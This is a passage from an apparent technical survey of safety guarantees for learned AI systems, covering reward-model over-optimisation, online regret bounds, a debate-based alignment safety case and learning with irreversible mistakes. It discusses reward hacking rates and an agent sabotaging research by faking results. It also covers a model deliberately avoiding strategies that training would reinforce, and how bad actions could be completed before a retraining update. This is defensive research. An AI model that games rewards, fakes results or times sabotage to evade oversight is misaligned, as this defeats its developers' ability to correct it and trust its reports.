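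*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* proves that similar problems persist with the kinds of regularisation common in RLHF. These penalties can help, but they do not always make up for data that leave out important situations.

A small enough divergence does give a guarantee. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation between two policies is at most √(KL/2). If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average true reward is therefore at most √(KL/2) below the reference policy's. With a divergence of 0.02 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), the fall is at most 0.1. The guarantee becomes vacuous at 2 nats, which is roughly the divergence from generating 20 responses and keeping the one with the highest predicted reward.

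If rewards have no upper limit, even a tiny divergence can be unsafe. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied reward models with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. A policy can then raise its average score by any amount, while its divergence stays close to zero, by very rarely producing a response that the reward model greatly overrates. Its true quality need not improve. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, relaxing the penalty on divergence does improve true quality, but Kwa and colleagues note that independence probably fails in practice.

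### Coverage conditions

Offline reinforcement learning, which trains policies on a fixed set of data, usually rules out the mismatch by assuming coverage, also called concentrability. This means that the data contain enough of what a policy would do. One common measure is the coverage coefficient

C(π) = E[ π(a)/π₀(a) ], with a drawn from π.

The coefficient is 1 for the reference policy. It is 1,000 for a policy that always takes the bad action, because that policy takes the action 1,000 times as often as the reference policy does.

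The coefficient limits how far the reward model's error can grow. If ε² now stands for the expected squared error on the data, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

expected error under π ≤ √( C(π) · ε² ).

For the bad action, the limit is √(1,000 × 0.001) = 1, exactly the reward model's error on it. For a policy that chooses evenly among the 999 good actions, the limit is about 0.03.

If every policy that training might produce has a low coefficient, a low test error guarantees low regret. This condition, all-policy concentrability, is very demanding because it applies even to policies the developers would never want. Single-policy concentrability requires the data to cover only the comparator policy well, but the learning method must then be pessimistic, lowering its estimates for actions whose rewards the data leave uncertain.

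Even single-policy coverage can be hard to achieve for long responses. If the coefficient is 1.1 for each token and the tokens are independent, the coefficient for a 200-token response is 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million. Keeping the error under the new policy below 0.1 would then require a squared error below 10⁻¹⁰ on the data.

A better algorithm cannot remove this dependence. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) studied methods that use an imperfect reward model to choose among a language model's responses. They proved that for every such method there are cases with a regret of at least a quarter of √(C · ε²), where C is an upper bound on the comparator's coverage coefficient. This is a worst-case result, so a method can do much better on a particular problem.

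Algorithms can still make better use of the coverage they have. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proposes relying mainly on a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence instead of the KL penalty. This divergence equals (C(π) − 1)/2, so using it penalises poor coverage directly. An action's probability can grow by a factor exponential in 1/β under a KL penalty, but only by a factor proportional to 1/β under a chi-squared penalty. The table applies both penalties to the 1,000 actions.

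| Weight β | Probability of bad action, KL | Probability of bad action, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27% | 0.20% |
| 0.05 | 0.73% | 0.30% |
| 0.02 | 13% | 0.60% |
| 0.01 | 96% | 1.1% |

A given weight is not equally strict under the two penalties, so the results within a row are not directly comparable. The chi-squared penalty also restrains good actions that are rare in the data, so one really worth 1 would be just as unlikely as the bad action.

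In an example by Huang and colleagues, the reward model's mistake comes from missing data. Half of the reference policy's responses are of a common type worth 0.5, and nearly all the others are worth 0. Two rare types each have a probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. One is worth 1 and the other 0. With 1,000 comparisons, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare type appears in the data, in which case a reward model that swaps their values fits the data as well as the correct one.

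If training uses the swapped model and a KL penalty with weight β = 0.05, the policy chooses the worthless rare type about 96% of the time. A higher weight avoids this in this case, but the paper constructs a harder one in which no weight works well. With a suitable weight, the chi-squared method's regret against the common response shrinks roughly like 1/√n. Its guarantee assumes that the set of policies it considers includes the best one under the penalty. Choosing the ideal weight also requires knowing the comparator's coverage, which developers usually don't know.

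For an agent that acts over many steps, penalising changes in its choice of actions may not be enough, because small changes can together lead it into very different situations. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compared penalties in five environments, including one where the policy affects a patient's glucose levels. Penalising changes in how often the agent reached each state and took each action there consistently worked better than penalising changes in its choice of actions alone. The chi-squared version often did better than the KL version.

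### Measured over-optimisation

Over-optimisation of a reward model happens when further training raises the predicted reward but lowers the true one. Measuring it is expensive because people have to judge many responses. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences. They then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

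The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are fitted constants, unrelated to the penalty weight above. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one that the proxy rates highest. On its curve, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000.

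Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. There was weak evidence that proxies with the same validation loss were equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and amount of data. Test error may therefore be informative when the data come from similar sources, but it gives no guarantee. The KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

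Some methods train the policy directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods over-optimise too, and that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted their results.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their model, responses have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, p the share of all responses that suit a given prompt, and K the KL divergence, the gain in average true reward is at most

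σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ).

The first term limits what any policy can gain by moving K nats from the reference policy. The second arises because the data contain no information about a response that appears in no comparison. The policy can at best pick the response with the highest reward among the compared responses that suit the prompt, and the highest of k normally distributed values is only about √(2 ln k) standard deviations above the mean. Once K exceeds roughly ln(pM), moving further from the reference policy cannot raise this limit and may do nothing except exploit the proxy's errors.

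The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). The highest gold score grew roughly in line with √(ln M). If it were exactly proportional, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on ln M fitted almost equally well, with an R² (the share of variation that a curve explains) of 0.990, against 0.992 for √(ln M). The data clearly rule out growth like √M, whose R² was 0.803.

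These studies use a model in place of human judgement. Huang and colleagues also measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. When they used a reward model called OASST to choose the best of N answers, accuracy rose at first and then fell as N grew. In the 1,000-action example, drawing more samples can make the result worse because the chance that the bad action is among the candidates rises from about 1% with 10 samples to 63% with 1,000. A pessimistic method based on the chi-squared penalty avoided the decline on GSM8K.

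### How often the worst case occurs

Results from 2026 range from little damage to a severe loss of accuracy. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models on rewards from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. In a medical task, the gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and later fell to about 28%, while the proxy score rose to 72%. In a science task, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

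*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a larger failure in a small experiment on legal reasoning. After training, accuracy on 320 held-out questions was 43 percentage points lower, and the answers were longer, with more citations and legal jargon. Early in training, accuracy on 84 questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45, even though the recorded KL divergence stayed below 0.01. If that figure covered whole responses, Pinsker's inequality would limit the change to about 8 points. The figure is probably an average per token, and with only 84 questions, some of the fall may also be chance. Developers therefore can't base a guarantee on a low reported divergence unless they know how the software calculated it.

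The heavy-tailed failure looks less likely with the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested. Two open models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, scored thousands of token sequences, and the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. A deliberate search for overrated inputs found only sequences that the language model would almost never write. A policy that produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time would diverge from the language model by about 13 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. Future reward models could still produce scores with heavier tails.

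Other experiments measure how often models exploit flaws in a reward that a program calculates. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight off-the-shelf models learned to exploit the flaw during reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning that introduced them to such exploits, most of the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models learned to do so, and two reached rates above 96%. On tasks that required tools, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found exploit rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. These rates depend heavily on the task and do not show how often a learned reward model with a low test error leads to a bad policy.

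Over-optimisation is therefore common enough to plan for, but not inevitable. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, concludes that a rising proxy score can accompany better, unchanged or worse true performance. The outcome also depends on training details that a test of the reward model does not cover. *SimHack* (2026) found that changing the order of training prompts, the number of responses sampled or the learning rate could greatly change how reward hacking developed, even when training started from the same policy.

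Developers can avoid relying on the reward model's certificate by testing the policy after optimisation. With 1,000 fresh responses, Hoeffding's margin at 95% confidence is about 3.9 percentage points. People or another trusted source need to judge these responses, because the reward model would repeat the errors that the policy has learned to exploit.

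## Regret bounds for agents that keep learning

The certificates described so far depend on the distribution that the test cases came from. Adversarial online learning removes this dependence. Its standard bound on cumulative regret holds for any losses that an adversary fixes in advance for the candidate policies. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) notes that the bound assumes only that the losses are bounded. The bound would still hold if the share of unusual tasks in the warehouse rose from 1% to 10%, or changed every day.

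### The Hedge algorithm

Suppose the warehouse company has N candidate policies for predicting whether an aisle is clear. Before each task, the robot picks one policy and acts on its prediction. Afterwards, a person records whether the aisle was clear, so the company learns which policies were right, including those the robot did not use.

Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, shows that an agent can be wrong in every round if it always uses the candidate with the lowest total loss so far. With two candidates, an adversary can arrange the losses so that the current leader is always wrong in the next round, while each candidate is wrong in only about half the rounds. Any other deterministic method has the same weakness, because the adversary can predict its next choice.

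Hedge, an algorithm that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1997, chooses at random instead. In round t it gives candidate a the weight

w(t, a) = e^(−η · L(t−1, a)),

where L(t−1, a) is the candidate's total loss in earlier rounds and the learning rate η sets how strongly past losses count. The probability of picking a candidate is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

The proof of the regret bound tracks this sum, W(t). The sum shrinks quickly when the learner's losses are large, but it never falls below the best candidate's weight. Let m(t) be the learner's expected loss in round t, M its expected total loss over T rounds, and L* the total loss of the best candidate.

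1. All the weights start at 1, so W(1) = N.
2. Round t multiplies each weight by e^(−η·ℓ(t, a)). The sum therefore changes by the average of these factors under the learner's own probabilities. Since losses lie between 0 and 1, this average is at most e^(−η·m(t) + η²/8), by the same lemma that gives Hoeffding's margin.
3. Over T rounds, W(T+1) ≤ N · e^(−ηM + η²T/8).
4. The best candidate's weight is part of the sum, so W(T+1) ≥ e^(−ηL*).
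5. Combining the last two steps and taking logarithms gives M − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives

expected regret ≤ √( (T ln N) / 2 ).

Seldin proves a bound twice as large in his main text and leaves a sharper analysis as an exercise. *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (2021) also describes Hedge as minimax optimal, so no other algorithm has a worst-case guarantee that grows more slowly.

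### A million rounds with 1,000 candidates

With 1,000 candidates and a million rounds, the expected regret is at most about 1,858, or 0.0019 per round. The learning rate is about 0.0074, so a candidate with 100 more failures than another gets a little under half the other's weight.

If a disaster counts as a loss of 1 and every other outcome as a loss of 0, the learner may have 1,858 more disasters than the best fixed candidate. If that candidate would have had 500, the learner could have 2,358, nearly five times as many.

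These figures are averages over Hedge's random choices. *Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade against a Smooth Adversary* (2026) stresses that the expectation is taken only over these choices, so the bound holds for every realisation of the losses. Unlucky choices can still raise the total, but by Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that it exceeds its expected value by more than about 1,224 is at most 5%.

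The number of candidates has little effect on the bound, because only its logarithm appears there. The smallest adaptors for safety judges are 80 bits, and a company could in theory run Hedge over every possible adaptor of that size. The limit would rise only to about 5,270, but the algorithm would have to update about 10²⁴ weights in every round. For large models, computation is therefore a more serious obstacle than the bound.

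### An artificial comparison

The machine-learning researcher Ben Recht finds the comparison behind regret confusing. In his *Should Have Known Better* (2026), one player guesses in each round whether another is thinking of red or blue. Regret measures the guesser against a comparator that knows the entire sequence in advance but must name the same colour every time. If the sequence has equal numbers of red and blue, the comparator is right in half the rounds. A player who guesses at random has no expected regret, despite being wrong half the time on average, because the comparator does no better.

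Recht objects that regret compares a learner that has a flexible strategy but lacks information with a benchmark that has the information but a restricted strategy, so a small difference between their scores may not be interesting. He finds regret more reasonable when chance alone produces the outcomes and the probabilities stay fixed. In a medical trial of two treatments, for example, the best policy is to give everyone the better treatment, so regret measures what patients lose while doctors find out which treatment is better.

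The objection is weaker for the robot than for the guessing game. The robot's candidates are policies that can respond to what the cameras show, so a fixed candidate can give different answers in different rounds. But if all 1,000 candidates fail when the floor is reflective, a learner with zero regret fails there too.

### Missing, late and false feedback

Hedge needs to know every candidate's loss in every round, which is realistic when the candidates only make judgements that somebody can check later. If they steer the robot along different routes, the company sees only what happened on the route taken. This is called bandit feedback, after the gambler who learns only what the chosen slot machine pays. The regret bound for EXP3, a standard algorithm for this setting, is √(7TN ln N). For 1,000 candidates and a million rounds, the bound is about 220,000, or 0.22 per round, more than a hundred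 times the bound for Hedge.

Delayed feedback also loosens the bound. Suppose each loss arrives just in time for the choice 100 rounds later. The company can run 100 copies of Hedge in rotation, so that each copy has its feedback before its next turn. Each copy then learns from only 10,000 rounds, and their regrets add up to at most about 18,600, ten times the bound without delay.

False feedback can do more damage than either. If the recorded losses differ from the true ones by at most C in total, the learner's true loss can be C higher than recorded and the best candidate's can be C lower, so the regret bound rises by up to 2C. If the people who check the aisles are completely wrong about 1% of a million tasks, C is 10,000 and the bound rises from 1,858 to 21,858. At this error rate, further training does not reduce the added term per task, because the total grows in proportion to the number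 of tasks.

### Actions that change later losses

Ordinary regret scores the comparator on the losses that actually occurred. If workers start walking in front of a robot because it always stops for them, the comparator is scored in the same crowded aisles, even if the aisles would have stayed clear had the robot followed the comparator instead.

Low regret can be misleading when the environment reacts to the learner, as Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) describe in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. Suppose that choosing one particular action gives every action a loss of 1 in the next round. An algorithm that always chooses this action has a loss of 1 in every round after the first, but its regret stops growing because each comparator is assigned the same losses. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise says that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation when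 the adversary adapts to the learner.

Arora and colleagues instead propose policy regret, which is the learner's loss minus the loss it would have suffered by playing the best fixed action from the start, with the environment reacting to that action. If the environment doesn't react to the learner, policy regret equals standard regret.

Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than T when losses can depend on all of the learner's past actions. Their proof takes any action that the learner picks in the first round with some probability p above zero. The first round has zero loss. If the learner picked that action, every later round has a loss of 1 whatever the learner does. Otherwise, every later round has zero loss. The learner has no way of knowing in advance which action triggers the losses. Ordinary regret is zero because all actions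 have the same loss within each round, but policy regret is about pT, or roughly half a million when p is 0.5 and T is a million.

A guarantee is possible if the environment reacts only to the last m actions. The learner repeats each choice for a block of τ rounds and treats the block as a single round. Earlier choices can then affect only the first m rounds of each block. If R(J) is the ordinary regret bound for J rounds, and τ is larger than m, policy regret is at most

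τ · R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

For EXP3 with ten candidates, a million rounds and an environment that reacts to the last ten actions, this gives a policy regret bound of about 222,000 with the best block length. The ordinary regret bound for the same ten candidates is about 12,700. With 1,000 candidates, the policy regret bound exceeds a million and is vacuous.

Strategic opponents can also exploit an algorithm with low ordinary regret. Hartline reviews results showing that some opponents can gain more against such algorithms than they could by committing to a strategy against a player who responds optimally. Algorithms with low swap regret prevent this extra gain. Swap regret compares the learner with versions of itself that follow a rule such as "whenever you chose A, choose B instead".

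### Worst-case regret, Bayesian regret and mistake bounds

The bound for Hedge limits worst-case regret, which *Adversarial Online Learning with Temporal Feedback Graphs* (2024) defines as the largest regret over all sequences of losses. Bayesian regret is the average regret over environments drawn from a prior. A worst-case bound also limits Bayesian regret for every prior over the same environments, since an average can't exceed the maximum, but a bound on Bayesian regret does not necessarily limit worst-case regret.

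Suppose the prior assigns 1% probability to warehouses with reflective floors. An agent with a regret of 0.5 per round there and zero elsewhere has a Bayesian regret of only 0.005 per round, but a customer with a reflective floor would still face the full 0.5. Choosing a prior over environments also raises the same difficulties as choosing a certification distribution. AISI lists the further problem of finding a prior that favours simple hypotheses and lets a computer calculate both Bayesian regret and the best plan in a reasonable time.

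Some theorems limit the total number of mistakes without comparing it to another policy's. Suppose one of the 1,000 candidates is always right about whether the aisle is clear. The robot can follow the majority of the candidates that have made no mistakes so far. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half of the remaining candidates drop out, so the robot makes at most nine mistakes, however many rounds there are.

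The limit of nine is far better than 1,858, and it is absolute. But it holds only if one candidate is perfect, which Hedge does not require. If even the best candidate errs occasionally, the method may eliminate all of them. The theorem also allows the ninth mistake to come after years without an error.

### Turning regret into a generalisation bound

Suppose now that the cases are i.i.d. after all. The robot runs Hedge for T rounds, and the company then picks one of the T rounds at random and deploys the candidate the robot used in it. Hedge chose that candidate before its case arrived, so the loss in that round is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's risk. Averaging over the rounds gives

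expected risk of the deployed policy ≤ risk of the best candidate + √( (ln N) / 2T ).

With 1,000 candidates and a million cases, the added term is again 0.0019. Theorists call this step online-to-batch conversion. The company can average the predictions from all the rounds instead of picking one at random if the loss is convex, meaning that the loss of an average prediction is at most the average of the losses.

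The added term is almost the same as the margin that Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give for a choice among 1,000 policies. That margin has ln(N/δ) instead of ln N because it holds with a stated confidence rather than on average.

Recht's *Arbitrary Geometry* (2026) presents this conversion as one of the best reasons to study regret. He doubts that regret against an adversary is useful on its own, but he values it as a simple way to get results that people want. For certification, though, the conversion brings back the assumption, which regret seemed to avoid, that new cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. The company's guarantee depends on that assumption and applies to a policy that no longer learns.

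### Online training as a safety argument

An agent that continues to learn during deployment does not need the conversion. Christiano's *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2021) bases a safety argument on this. When the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but its developers keep retraining it on the decisions it faces. In a low-stakes setting, these periods of adjustment do little total harm.

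Christiano makes this precise with two quantities. The first, ρ, is the largest difference in value that a single decision can make. The second, k, is the latency, the number of steps before the developers can retrain the system on a decision's results. The aim is to get a total value within about

ρk√T

of what an aligned model, one that acts as its developers intend, would have achieved over T decisions. If ρ is one unit and k is 10, the gap after a million decisions is about 10,000 units, or 0.01 per decision, ignoring a constant factor. If k is 1,000, the gap is a million units, which is as bad as losing one unit on every decision.

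His definition of value also addresses the problem that motivates policy regret. The value of an output includes all its later consequences, assuming the system acts as intended from then on, so an output that makes later rounds worse counts as bad immediately. The total regret is the sum of these losses over all decisions.

Nobody can calculate such values, however. Christiano acknowledges that the best decision may depend on facts for which feedback takes years, so developers would have to settle for a weaker goal, such as doing as well as the aligned model in expectation.

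He also acknowledges that the √T bound for gradient descent is proved only for convex losses, and neural networks do not have convex losses. He replies that if training fails to find the best network, this limits the aligned model too, so the useful comparator is the best model that training can find. He considers this argument heuristic but probably sound, and says the experiments he knows of broadly agree with it. The argument may be a good reason to expect online training to work, but it does not yet provide a certificate because it isn't a proved bound.

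### A safety case based on debate

Developers write a safety case to argue, from stated evidence, that their system is safe to use for a given purpose. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, use online training in a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection for, say, 12 hours at a time. It then sends out a report resembling a research paper, and the company resets the datacentre. The main danger they consider is that the agent sabotages research, for instance by faking results.

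The developers train the agent through debate. In Buhl and colleagues' version, one model breaks its answer down into smaller claims, and a second estimates how likely each claim is to be true. A model that simulates human judgement decides the outcome. The safety case has four premises.

Training must have converged to an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither of the two models could gain much by switching to a different policy. Rewards that level off are evidence that training has settled, but not necessarily at such an equilibrium, because a model might deliberately avoid strategies that training would reinforce. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule this out reliably.

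At that equilibrium, honest answers must win, so that the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases. This condition fails if a debater can win with a false argument whose flaw is too hard for either model to find. It also fails if human judgement is systematically wrong, since training would then reward the errors.

Online training supports the premise that errors stay rare during deployment. The developers use debate to evaluate every action the agent takes, and they retrain the agent every k steps with the same reward as before. They have to show that updates come often enough and reach every copy of the model.

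Buhl and colleagues argue that the remaining errors are tolerable. They assume that every error is as harmful as possible, but argue that sabotage would take some number Z of bad actions and that the agent is unlikely to take that many in one run. The report also has to pass several debates before anyone uses it.

Online training cannot compensate for a failure of the second premise. Buhl and colleagues give a version of the regret bound with an extra term,

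ρk√T + ρε′T,

again ignoring constants. With ρ = 1, k = 10 and ε′ = 0.1%, the first term is 10,000 after a million decisions and the second is 1,000. After a billion decisions, they are about 316,000 and a million. The loss per decision therefore never falls below about 0.001, however long training continues.

The fourth premise also requires more than a low average error rate. If the agent takes 10,000 actions in each of 1,000 runs, an overall error rate of 0.1% allows 10,000 errors, enough to make every action in one run harmful. Frequent retraining makes it harder for errors to concentrate in this way, but an agent updated every k actions can still take up to k bad actions before the first update. If k is 100 and sabotage takes 50 bad actions, the agent could complete the sabotage before that update.

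AISI points out in its research agenda that online training gives only an average-case regret bound, so single errors can still occur. Buhl and colleagues therefore limit their argument to low-stakes settings, and conclude that even there it is not strong with current techniques.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises this kind of safety case from the standpoint of established safety-critical industries. Those industries use safety cases to consider hazards throughout a system's life, while AI researchers have tended to justify a system after developing it. Online training partly addresses this criticism because it continues while the agent is in use, but it corrects an error only after the agent has made it.

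### The speed of human feedback

People may also be too slow to supply the feedback. If an agent takes 100 actions per second and a reviewer needs ten minutes to judge one, the agent takes 60,000 more actions before the first judgement arrives.

A critic raised a problem with regret bounds in an online discussion of Christiano's research agenda, which included iterated amplification, a method in which people work with copies of an AI system to supervise the training of a more capable one. An agent may make far fewer errors in training than its regret bound allows, and a change in its inputs could cause the remaining errors at any time after deployment. The developers would then need new human feedback while the system was working much faster than people can. They would have to either slow the system down, perhaps losing to competitors, or continue without enough supervision.

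A defender of the agenda agreed that the missing errors could appear later, and said the same is true of any machine-learning system. He hoped to make people much less necessary by breaking each question down until only very simple ones remained, or to remove people from the process entirely. An agent that had learned to answer those simple questions reliably might not need new human feedback when the harder questions changed. He put the chance of achieving this above 50% if iterated amplification works at all. Without it, he was not sure any formal guarantee was possible.

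Buhl and colleagues' simulated judge is another way to address the same problem. It can keep up with the agent, but the regret bound then depends on how accurately the judge reproduces human judgement. If the judge is completely wrong about 1% of a million actions, its errors could add 20,000 units of regret, more than ten times the original limit for Hedge.

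## Irreversible mistakes and agents that ask for help

A bound on cumulative regret allows a learner to make mistakes as long as they become rarer. Such a bound is little use if the first mistake leads into a trap, because no later improvement can make up for it.

### The problem of the two doors

Suppose a robot starts in front of two identical doors. One leads to a warehouse, where the robot earns a reward of 1 at every step for ever. The other leads to a stairwell, where the robot falls, nobody can retrieve it, and it earns 0 for ever. In environment A the warehouse is behind the left door, and in environment B it is behind the right.

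Let p be the probability that the learner opens the left door first. It has seen nothing that could tell A from B, so p is the same in both. The best policy for either environment earns T over T steps. The learner's expected regret is therefore

(1 − p) · T in environment A, and

p · T in environment B.

These add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more. The proof covers every learner, including those that choose at random, and more computing power does not help. The robot finds out which environment it is in after one step, when it can no longer use the information.

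In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untried action might lead to either, so a learner takes a serious risk whether it tries the action or ignores it.

A prior that favours environment A lowers the robot's Bayesian regret, but its regret in environment B can still be T.

The result also depends on what information the comparator has. If a fair coin flip determines where the warehouse is after the robot has chosen a door, no policy can earn more than T/2 on average, so every policy has zero regret.

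### Resets and recoverable states

Most regret bounds for Markov decision processes assume that the agent can recover from any mistake. One way to ensure this is to divide time into episodes and reset the environment to its starting state after each. With 1,000 episodes of 100 steps and at most one point per step, a robot that opens the wrong door once loses 100 of a possible 100,000 points. A simulator can be fully reset. In a real warehouse, staff can carry the robot back to its charging station every night, but they cannot undo an injury to a worker.

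Other theorems assume that the process is "communicating", meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. If the robot can climb back up the stairs in 50 steps, it loses about 50 points by choosing the wrong door. Plaut and colleagues object that a self-driving car cannot compensate for a crash by driving superbly later.

A less obvious approach is to measure regret from the agent's current state. This ignores damage already done, as ordinary regret does when the environment reacts to the learner, so a robot that has fallen down the stairs incurs no further regret.

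Developers can also give the agent information about the traps in advance. In some work on constrained Markov decision processes, they specify exactly which actions are unsafe. In other work, they give the agent one fully safe policy to start from, and someone resets it periodically. Either way, the developers must solve much of the safety problem before learning begins.

### Delegative reinforcement learning

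A mentor can supply the missing information when the agent needs it. In 2019, Vanessa Kosoy proved a regret bound for this approach, which she calls delegative reinforcement learning. The agent assigns probabilities to a list of hypotheses about its environment. It occasionally passes control to a mentor, whom Kosoy calls an adviser, and learns from the mentor's choices which actions are safe. At the two doors, the robot's hypotheses disagree about which door is safe, so it delegates. If the mentor opens the left door, the robot learns that this door is safe without trying either one.

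Kosoy assumes that the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. The agent can end up doing better than the mentor, even if the mentor is bad at the job. For example, a mentor that picks the best action 1% of the time has a 95% chance of picking it at least once in 300 delegations in the same state. The agent can then work out from its hypotheses which of the mentor's safe actions earns the most reward.

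The bound applies to an agent that runs forever and discounts later rewards, so a reward k steps ahead counts γᵏ times as much as an immediate one. The agent's average regret, measured against the best policy for the true environment, goes to zero as the discount factor γ approaches 1 and the distant future gets more weight. The agent doesn't need resets or a way back from every state.

The theorem covers only finitely many hypotheses and states, and its regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states. A warehouse with 50 shelves, each full or empty, has about 10¹⁵ states. An agent with cameras may never see the same state twice, so it needs a way to apply the mentor's advice about one state to similar states.

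### Survival as a product of chances

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, set rewards aside and studied survival alone. They define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm. Let μ(t) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through the whole run is then the product

μ(1) · μ(2) · … · μ(T).

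If every step is 99.9% safe, the chance of surviving 1,000 steps is about 37%. Regret here is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's.

Low average regret, the usual goal, is far too weak when mistakes can be irreversible. A learner that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps averages only 0.001 mistakes per step. But if each mistake has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the learner has about one chance in 23,000 of avoiding one. Plaut and colleagues therefore require total regret to go to zero as the length of the run, T, grows. The total cannot shrink during a run, but developers can choose stricter settings for a run of a million steps than for a run of a thousand.

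The agent never observes the probabilities μ(t), because in practice one sees only whether a catastrophe occurred. It learns entirely from queries, in which the mentor shows what they would do in the current situation. To apply an answer elsewhere, the agent relies on an assumption called local generalisation. Write m(x) for the mentor's action in situation x, and μ(x, a) for the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action a. The assumption is that for some constant c,

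| μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′)) | ≤ c · (distance between x and x′).

In words, the mentor's action for a similar situation is almost as safe as the mentor's action for this one.

Even with this assumption, the general result is negative. If the number of queries grows more slowly than T, the worst-case regret goes to 1, which means the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. An agent can avoid this only if the rate at which it asks for help does not fall to zero.

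The proof represents the possible situations as numbers from 0 to 1 and divides that range into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe. The other is slightly dangerous in the middle of the section and harmless at the edges, so that local generalisation holds. A query in one section gives no information about any other.

With c = 1 and 10,000 sections, each wrong action has at most a one in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and a one in 40,000 chance on average. If the agent makes 1,000 queries in a million steps, at least 9,000 sections contain no query, so the agent guesses wrong about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe through all of those wrong guesses is less than one in 50,000.

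This result holds even if the situations are i.i.d. and the agent knows all of them in advance, so it does not depend on distribution shift. The problem is hard because the number of sections grows with T, which allows the mentor's policy to be arbitrarily complicated.

Plaut and colleagues then assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if catastrophes were impossible. One sufficient condition is a finite Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner when some policy in the class is always right. The other is a finite VC dimension together with "smooth" situations, meaning that no situation is more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be under some fixed distribution. Under either condition, they give an algorithm whose total regret and query rate both go to zero.

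### High reward without resets

A robot that stands still may avoid every catastrophe but deliver nothing. The 2025 paper extends the guarantee to rewards in Markov decision processes with irreversible changes and infinitely many states. It defines regret as the difference between the total rewards of the mentor and the agent when both start from the same state and each chooses its own actions. If the mentor would have opened the warehouse door and the agent falls down the stairs, the agent's regret includes all the reward it can no longer earn.

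The algorithm for two possible actions begins with a finite list of policies that contains a close match for every policy in the class. The listed policies start with equal weights, and the memory starts empty. At each step, the robot does the following.

1. It observes the current state and proposes an action, choosing at random in proportion to the total weight of the policies that recommend each one.
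2. It searches its memory for the most similar state in which the mentor took the proposed action. If the distance is greater than a threshold ε, or there is no such state, the robot asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action, and stores the state and the action.
3. If the distance is at most ε, it takes the proposed action.
4. With a small probability k/T, it also asks the mentor in order to update the weights. Every policy that disagrees with the mentor has its weight multiplied by about 0.37, and the robot rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

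Steps 1 and 4 are a version of Hedge that limits how many times the robot departs from the mentor's policy. Steps 2 and 3 limit the cost of each departure. When the robot acts alone, the mentor has taken the same action in a state at most ε away, so by local generalisation a mistake adds at most cε to the chance of catastrophe. If the expected number of mistakes is R, the total added chance is at most

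c · ε · R.

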